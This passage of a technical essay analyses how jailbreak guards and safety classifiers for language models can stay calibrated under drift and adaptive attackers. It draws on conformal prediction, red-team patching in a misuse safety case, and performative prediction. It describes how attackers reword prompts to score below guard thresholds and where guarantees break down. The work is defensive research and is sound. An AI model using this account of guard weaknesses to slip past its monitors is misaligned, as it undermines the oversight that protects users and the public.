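The classifier first labels a new program as malicious or harmless. The revised system, Transcendent, then computes a conformal p-value by comparing the program with earlier ones that have the same label. Low p-values would be rare if old and new programs were exchangeable, so Transcendent treats a low p-value as a sign that the program differs from the earlier data and sets the program aside for an analyst. Barbero and colleagues argue that an ordinary conformal method's predictions are "not trustworthy" when the data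 drift, because exchangeability no longer holds.

The Transcendent study trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it month by month on apps from the following four years. The data set had 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious apps. The study measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random in less than a year. With rejection, two of the three versions of Transcendent kept F1 above 0.8 for two years on the apps they accepted. In both, the classifier would have missed every malicious app that the system rejected. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average.

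Barbero and colleagues also found that the original evaluation of Transcend was too easy. The evaluation simulated change over time by joining two separate collections of apps, which differed far more than apps from successive months normally do.

A rising rejection rate is not a dependable measure of how much performance has fallen. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) tested Transcendent on six families of Windows malware over two-month periods and correlated the rejection rate with the change in accuracy in the next period. The correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, averaged 0.23 across pairs of families for one version of Transcendent, although it reached 0.85 for one pair. Another version, which had done best on the Android apps, averaged −0.08. These averages are noisy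 because the study used small decision trees and few time periods, but they give little support for relying on the rejection rate alone.

An alarm of this kind also misses attacks written to score like ordinary conversation.

A developer can instead adjust to errors as they occur, as adaptive conformal inference does. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, apply this method to hourly quality scores for 50 AI agents. The scores combine benchmark results, adoption, public sentiment and signs of developer activity, and the system puts an interval around each score it forecasts. After a new release of one coding agent, Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and narrowed again over 48 hours. Fixed conformal intervals stayed the same width and lost coverage. In stable periods, the adaptive intervals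 were 8% wider than the fixed ones.

The example shows an adaptive method recovering from a release without being notified of it. But Gao and colleagues forecast quality, not attack success, and their system receives the true score as soon as the forecast period ends. A guard may never receive a signal that an attack succeeded. Adaptive intervals also widen only after errors, so a guard that worked this way would be exposed in the first hours after a patch. A developer who knows the release time could tighten the threshold in advance and relax it after recalibrating.

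### Evaluating a system that changes every day

Frequent patching raises the question of whether to certify each version at all. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the patching process as part of the system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a chosen level. The paper's hypothetical developer collects jailbreaks from its own classifiers, the internet and a reward programme, and retrains the model and its guards on them every 24 hours.

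During the evaluation, a red team tries to obtain answers to a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time each member spends per fulfilled request. The developer patches the model every 24 hours or after a red-teamer has fulfilled N requests, whichever comes first. N is the largest number of answers that an attacker could use in a day, which is three in the example. Patching only once a day would make the test unrealistic, because a red-teamer who found a jailbreak that works on every request could finish the whole list before the next patch, whereas a real attacker working on a long project can use only a few answers a day.

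This approach avoids the reuse error because the developer never calculates a success rate from attacks that were already used to make the patch. The developer counts the red team's attempts when they happen, and later patches make the next attempts harder. Clymer and colleagues also let the developer train on the red team's attacks only through this patching process, so that the safeguards do not specialise against that team.

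Instead of exchangeability, the argument assumes that red-teamers are, on average, more skilled than the novices the safeguards are meant to stop. A similar one-sided assumption would be enough for a conformal bound, which still holds if the guard misses no larger a share of real attacks than of calibration attacks at any threshold. Higher average skill doesn't guarantee this, since a less skilled attacker may use a method the red team never tried. The red-teamers' results are also not independent, because a patch prompted by one result affects all the others.

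Under the safety case, the developer has a month to respond if the safeguards fail. In one simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after the appearance of a jailbreak that defeats all of them. This delay depends on made-up parameters and on the assumption that an attacker needs weeks or months to cause serious harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument would probably fail for harms that need only a few requests.

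### How long it takes to patch everything

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how long repeated patching takes to remove every weakness from a fixed list. In their simplest example, there are N working attacks. Each round of testing picks one of the N at random, and the developer repairs it if it still works. When k attacks remain, a round finds one of them with probability k/N, so the average wait for the next repair is N/k rounds. Adding these waits gives

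expected rounds = N/N + N/(N−1) + … + N/1 = N · H_N,

where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

For N = 100, this is about 519 rounds, of which only 100 find something new. The first 50 repairs take about 69 rounds and the last 10 take about 293. If each daily patch follows one round of testing, the whole process takes about 17 months.

The average success rate becomes low much earlier. Each attack still works after t rounds with probability 0.99ᵗ, so an attacker who picks from the list at random succeeds less than 5% of the time after 299 rounds. On average, about five attacks still work then. A 5% bound would be valid for random attackers, but an attacker who knows one of the five would succeed every time until the developer happened to find it.

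Patches that generalise shorten the process considerably. If the 100 attacks fall into 10 families of 10, and patching one attack stops its whole family, the expected time drops to 10 · H₁₀, or about 29 rounds. Generalisation also determines whether a patch trained on 10 successful attacks will stop new ones.

Patching faster has a more limited effect. In another part of the model, the attacker and the developer race to find the same weakness. If they search equally fast, the attacker finds it first half the time, however quickly the developer patches after a break-in. Patching within a day instead of a week shortens the average time the attacker can exploit the weakness by a factor of seven, but it does not make the first success less likely for a given amount of searching by the attacker.

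The figure of 519 rounds also depends on every repair working and later updates preserving it. If a repair works only half the time but failed repairs do no damage, the expected time doubles to about 1,037 rounds. Losing earlier repairs is worse, because the process may never finish. If each round's update has a 0.1% chance of undoing each earlier repair, the number of working attacks levels off at about nine, where new repairs balance lost ones. The large swings that Shihab and colleagues measured after ordinary fine-tuning suggest that a developer should test for lost repairs after every update, although the swings do not show how often updates undo security repairs.

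The list of attacks may also grow, for example when a model gains new tools or can read longer documents. Majumdar and Chavan prove that persistent testing can still patch each attack eventually, even if at every moment some other attack remains open. Their result does not establish whether repeated retraining settles into a stable state when attackers adapt to each patch.

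## When attacker and defender keep responding to each other

A patch changes what attackers try next, and their new attacks prompt the next patch. Statisticians study such loops as performative prediction, in which acting on a model's predictions changes the data the model later receives. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Applicants may also change their finances to get a better prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) treats adversarial attacks as another case of performative prediction.

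Three recent papers extend conformal methods to this setting. They test the methods on loans, spam and simulated data but not on jailbreaks, so the guard examples in this section are inferences from their results.

### How a guard changes the attacks it meets

The theory uses three terms.

- The distribution map gives, for each rule θ that a developer could deploy, the distribution D(θ) of the data that follow.
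- A stable point is a rule that is the best choice for the data it brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same rule.
- The sensitivity L is the most that the distribution can move per unit of change in the rule.

Suppose a guard gives scores between 0 and 1 and blocks every conversation that scores at or below a threshold t. Attack scores are spread evenly between 0.02 and 0.42 until attackers study the guard. They then use blander wording, which raises every attack score by 0.5t. The developer recalibrates at α = 5% on a large sample of current attacks, which gives a new threshold of 0.4 + 0.5t, and the attackers respond again.

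| Round | Threshold | Attack success rate after attackers respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.600 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.700 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 0.750 | 11.3% |
| 5 | 0.775 | 8.1% |

The threshold approaches a stable point at 0.8. Attackers facing 0.8 raise their scores by 0.4, and recalibrating on those attacks gives 0.8 again, with a success rate of 5%. Until the threshold reaches that point, the success rate exceeds 5% in every round, although each threshold was correct for the attacks used to compute it.

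A stable point can also be useless. If attackers raised their scores by the full t, each recalibration would add 0.4 to the threshold, and by the third round the guard would block everything and continue to do so.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable rule if the loss is smooth and strongly curved and the sensitivity is low enough. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also show that the stable rule need not have the lowest loss, because a different rule might lead to easier data.

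### Preparing for every response at once

A developer who knows what attackers can do need not wait for the loop to settle. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, have the developer list a set 𝒟 of possible manipulations in advance. The guarantee is

P(for every manipulation Δ in 𝒟, the prediction set for Δ(X) contains the true answer Y) ≥ 1−α.

Like robust conformal prediction, the method calibrates on worst-case scores. For each example, it uses the highest score that any manipulation in 𝒟 can produce. It doesn't require a stable point or a limit on L.

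In the guard example, no threshold exceeds 1, so attackers never raise a score by more than 0.5. The developer can therefore set the threshold at 0.9 from the start, and the 5% bound holds in every round. But this guard is stricter than necessary, because attackers facing 0.9 raise their scores by 0.45, to 0.87 at most, and none of them succeeds.

Besides exchangeability of the original examples, the guarantee has two conditions.

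- Manipulation must not change the true answer. For a guard, this means that a reworded attack must still be an attack.
- The manipulations in 𝒟 may depend on the score function but not on the calibrated threshold. The developer can get around this by including the attacker's best response to every possible threshold, as in the example.

If the real manipulation is missing from 𝒟, coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between it and the closest one in 𝒟. This bound is often useless, because two manipulations whose output texts always differ, even slightly, are at the maximum distance of 1. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend adding some randomness to the manipulations in 𝒟.

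They tested the method on a public collection of emails, with a 90% coverage target and senders who altered their emails to avoid the spam label. Ordinary conformal prediction covered the true label 15% of the time, and the strategic version covered it 91% of the time. However, the average prediction set grew by 1.06 labels out of only two possible, so many sets probably contained both "spam" and "not spam". Training the classifier on manipulated emails first made the sets more useful, because they grew by only 0.38 labels. Ordinary coverage was then 40% and strategic coverage was 90%.

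For text attacks, the hard part is writing down 𝒟. Csillag and colleagues suggest that a language model could simulate people's responses. A developer could use one to rewrite each calibration attack many times and keep the highest score, but the bound would then cover only the kinds of rewriting the model tries. In Csillag and colleagues' experiments on student records, manipulators could break coverage by searching longer than the calibration allowed for, unless it already allowed for a long search.

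### Relaxing the threshold in safe steps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, require less knowledge of what people can do. The developer starts with a threshold so strict that nothing goes wrong and lowers it gradually. In each round, the developer collects n fresh attacks aimed at the current threshold λ_old and picks the lowest λ for which

R̂(λ) + c + τ(λ_old − λ) ≤ α.

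Here R̂(λ) is the success rate that these attacks would have had under λ, and c allows for sampling error. The last term on the left allows for the attackers' response to the change. If no lower threshold qualifies, the procedure keeps the old one. It stops when the steps become very small.

This is safe as long as τ is at least γ, the most that the attackers' response can raise the success rate per unit of change in the threshold. With high probability, the current attacks would succeed under λ at a rate of at most α − τ(λ_old − λ). The attackers' response to the lower threshold adds at most γ(λ_old − λ), so the total stays at or below α.

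The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, the risk is at most α in every round and the final risk is within a chosen margin below α. It assumes a starting threshold with zero loss, a loss that is continuous in the threshold and never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and τ at least γ. The developer usually doesn't know γ and has to choose τ from knowledge of the problem.

In the guard example, γ is 1.25. With τ = 1.25 and no sampling error, the thresholds are 1, 0.96, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.84, 0.82, continuing towards 0.8. Ordinary recalibration approached 0.8 from below and let through up to 55% of attacks on the way, while this method never lets through more than 5%.

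The guard starts by blocking everyone, including harmless users. No step can be longer than α/τ, which is 0.04 here. The method also needs a lot of data. A developer who plans for 20 rounds with δ = 10% needs roughly 3,700 fresh attacks per round to keep c to one percentage point at a 5% success rate.

Li and colleagues tested the method on credit records, counting an error when someone was automatically approved and later fell seriously behind on payments. In the simulation, applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that got them approved. The error limit was 30% of all applicants, which is fairly lenient, since approving everyone would have produced an error rate of about 43%.

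With 2,000 applicants per round and an estimated γ of at most 1.38, the method stayed within its limit whenever τ was at least that large. Over 1,000 runs with τ = 1, it almost never missed its target range, although the theorem does not cover a τ that low. The failure rate passed the permitted 10% only when τ was somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. But the simulated applicants responded in one fixed way and never improved.

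### Coverage at the stable point

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, aim for coverage once the system has settled. They measure sensitivity by total variation distance, so

total variation distance between D(f) and D(g) ≤ L · d(f, g),

where d is a chosen measure of distance between two rules f and g.

The developer retrains repeatedly until the rule is within ε of the stable point, freezes it, and calibrates on fresh data gathered while it is deployed. Coverage at the stable point is then at least 1 − α − Lε, by the paper's transfer theorem. The fresh calibration gives coverage of 1 − α on data generated under the frozen rule. Those data differ from the data at the stable point by at most Lε in total variation distance, so coverage falls by at most Lε. With L = 0.5, ε = 0.02 and α = 5%, the error rate at the stable point is at most 6%.

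Mahrous and Di Pietro assume that people respond to the trained model but not to the threshold computed afterwards, whereas a guard's attackers respond to the threshold too. If we treat the threshold as part of the rule and the final calibration moves it by s, then by the same argument this increases the loss by at most L·s.

Getting close to the stable point takes more data when L is high, because errors in the prediction feed back into the outcome. Suppose an outcome has probability a + Lθ when the rule predicts θ. The stable prediction solves θ = a + Lθ, which gives θ = a/(1−L). An error of δ in estimating a therefore becomes an error of δ/(1−L) at the stable point. Since halving an estimate's error takes four times the data, the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1−L)². Mahrous and Di Pietro call this factor the price of performativity. It is 4 at L = 0.5, about 11 at L = 0.7 and 100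 at L = 0.9.

These multiples describe how the required sample size grows, but not its exact value. In one simulation, Mahrous and Di Pietro's fitted curve implies about 200 observations at L = 0 and 525 at L = 0.5, or 2.6 times as many. Their method achieves the 1/(1−L)² rate only for smooth, strongly curved losses. For a more general method, they derive a factor of 1/(1−L)³, or 1,000 at L = 0.9.

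Their proof that no procedure can beat the 1/(1−L)² rate also has a gap. It allows the developer to deploy any θ between 0 and 1, but at the extremes the outcome is nearly certain, so a small difference in its probability is easier to detect. With L = 0.9 and α = 10%, an observation at θ = 1 is about nine times as informative as one at the stable point. The argument holds if all the available rules lie near the stable point.

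### Two environments that look the same

The paper's abstract states that the guarantee becomes impossible when L > 1, but the theorem states L ≥ 1. The proof supports the theorem because it constructs two environments with L exactly 1, which also satisfy the looser limit for any larger L.

1. The rule is a number θ between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that an outcome is 1 and not 0. In the first environment, the true probability is always h higher than the prediction, up to a ceiling of 1−h. In the second, it is h lower, down to a floor of h. Changing θ by some amount changes the true probability by at most that amount, so L = 1.
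2. The first environment pushes predictions upwards until they reach 1−h, its only stable point. The second pushes them down to h.
3. For any θ that the developer deploys, the true probabilities in the two environments differ by at most 2h. If h = 0.0001, each observation has at most a 0.02% chance of revealing a difference. Over 1,000 observations, that adds up to at most 20%, so no procedure can reliably tell which environment it is in.
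4. At the first stable point the outcome is almost always 1, so {1} is the only prediction set that covers the outcome and still excludes something. At the second, it is {0}. A procedure that sees the same data in both environments must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

More data would separate these two environments, but a smaller h gives another pair that the larger sample cannot separate. The theorem therefore rules out a single procedure that works in every environment with L ≥ 1 for a given amount of data, but it does not rule out success in a particular environment. In the guard example, L is 1.25 if distance is the difference between thresholds, yet recalibration converges to a usable threshold with a 5% success rate.

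The proof also depends on requiring the set to be both valid and informative in nearly every run. Without that requirement, a useless strategy could meet a 5% marginal bound in both environments by returning every possible answer in a random 95% of runs.

### What L means for attackers

Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that L is large when features are easy to manipulate. In their example, people shift their features by an amount inversely proportional to how hard they are to change. Rewording a prompt takes an attacker almost no effort, so L is probably large for jailbreaks, although none of the three papers measures it.

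Total variation distance depends on how tightly the scores are bunched as well as on cost. If attack scores in the guard example were spread over a range of 0.04 instead of 0.4, the same response by attackers would give L = 12.5 instead of 1.25.

Attackers may also respond abruptly. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that performative prediction assumes a smooth response and does not model people's goals. If raising the threshold by 0.01 makes every attacker switch from one attack family to another, L is at least 100.

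The value of L depends on how the developer measures the distance between rules. If the guard's scores ran from 0 to 100, distances between thresholds would be 100 times larger, and L would fall from 1.25 to 0.0125 even though the attackers had not changed. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the distribution map using a model's predictions instead of its parameters, so two networks with identical outputs count as the same rule. This seems better suited to attackers who see only the outputs, but the developer still has to choose a scale.

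In the impossibility proof, the prediction and the outcome are both probabilities, so they have a natural scale, but a guard's threshold does not. Mahrous and Di Pietro advise developers to estimate L before deployment and to reduce it if it is 1 or more. For a guard, this advice means little until the developer has justified the choice of distance.

A low L does not guarantee the loop will settle, either. Suppose a developer has three guards: one tuned to attack family A, one tuned to B, and one that is strict on both but blocks more harmless conversations. Attackers use B against the first guard, A against the second, and an even mix against the third. If the developer always deploys the guard that would have done best on the latest attacks, the first two guards can alternate forever, and retraining never reaches the strict guard even though it is a stable point.

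If we set the distance between any two of these guards to 10, L is at most 0.1, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. This is a counterexample to the paper's claim about its more general method, which covers finite lists of rules. According to the proof, retraining soon gets close to the stable point, but here it does not. The version for smooth, strongly curved losses avoids the problem because it assumes each round of retraining brings the rule closer to that point.

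The distribution map may change over time. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. An attacker who learned a new technique last month violates this assumption, because an old guard redeployed today would face different attacks. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension in which the data also depend on their previous distribution, for example because only some people respond in each round. This covers attackers who adapt slowly to a new threshold, but only if they follow a fixed rule, so it does not account for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

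Developers have little evidence for estimating any of these quantities. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that built a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording the responses. Most experiments take a real data set and add a simulated response, as Li and colleagues did with the credit records. A developer could let a red team attack guards set to several thresholds and measure how the attacks change. The resulting estimate of L would describe that red team over the thresholds tested, but real attackers might respond more strongly.
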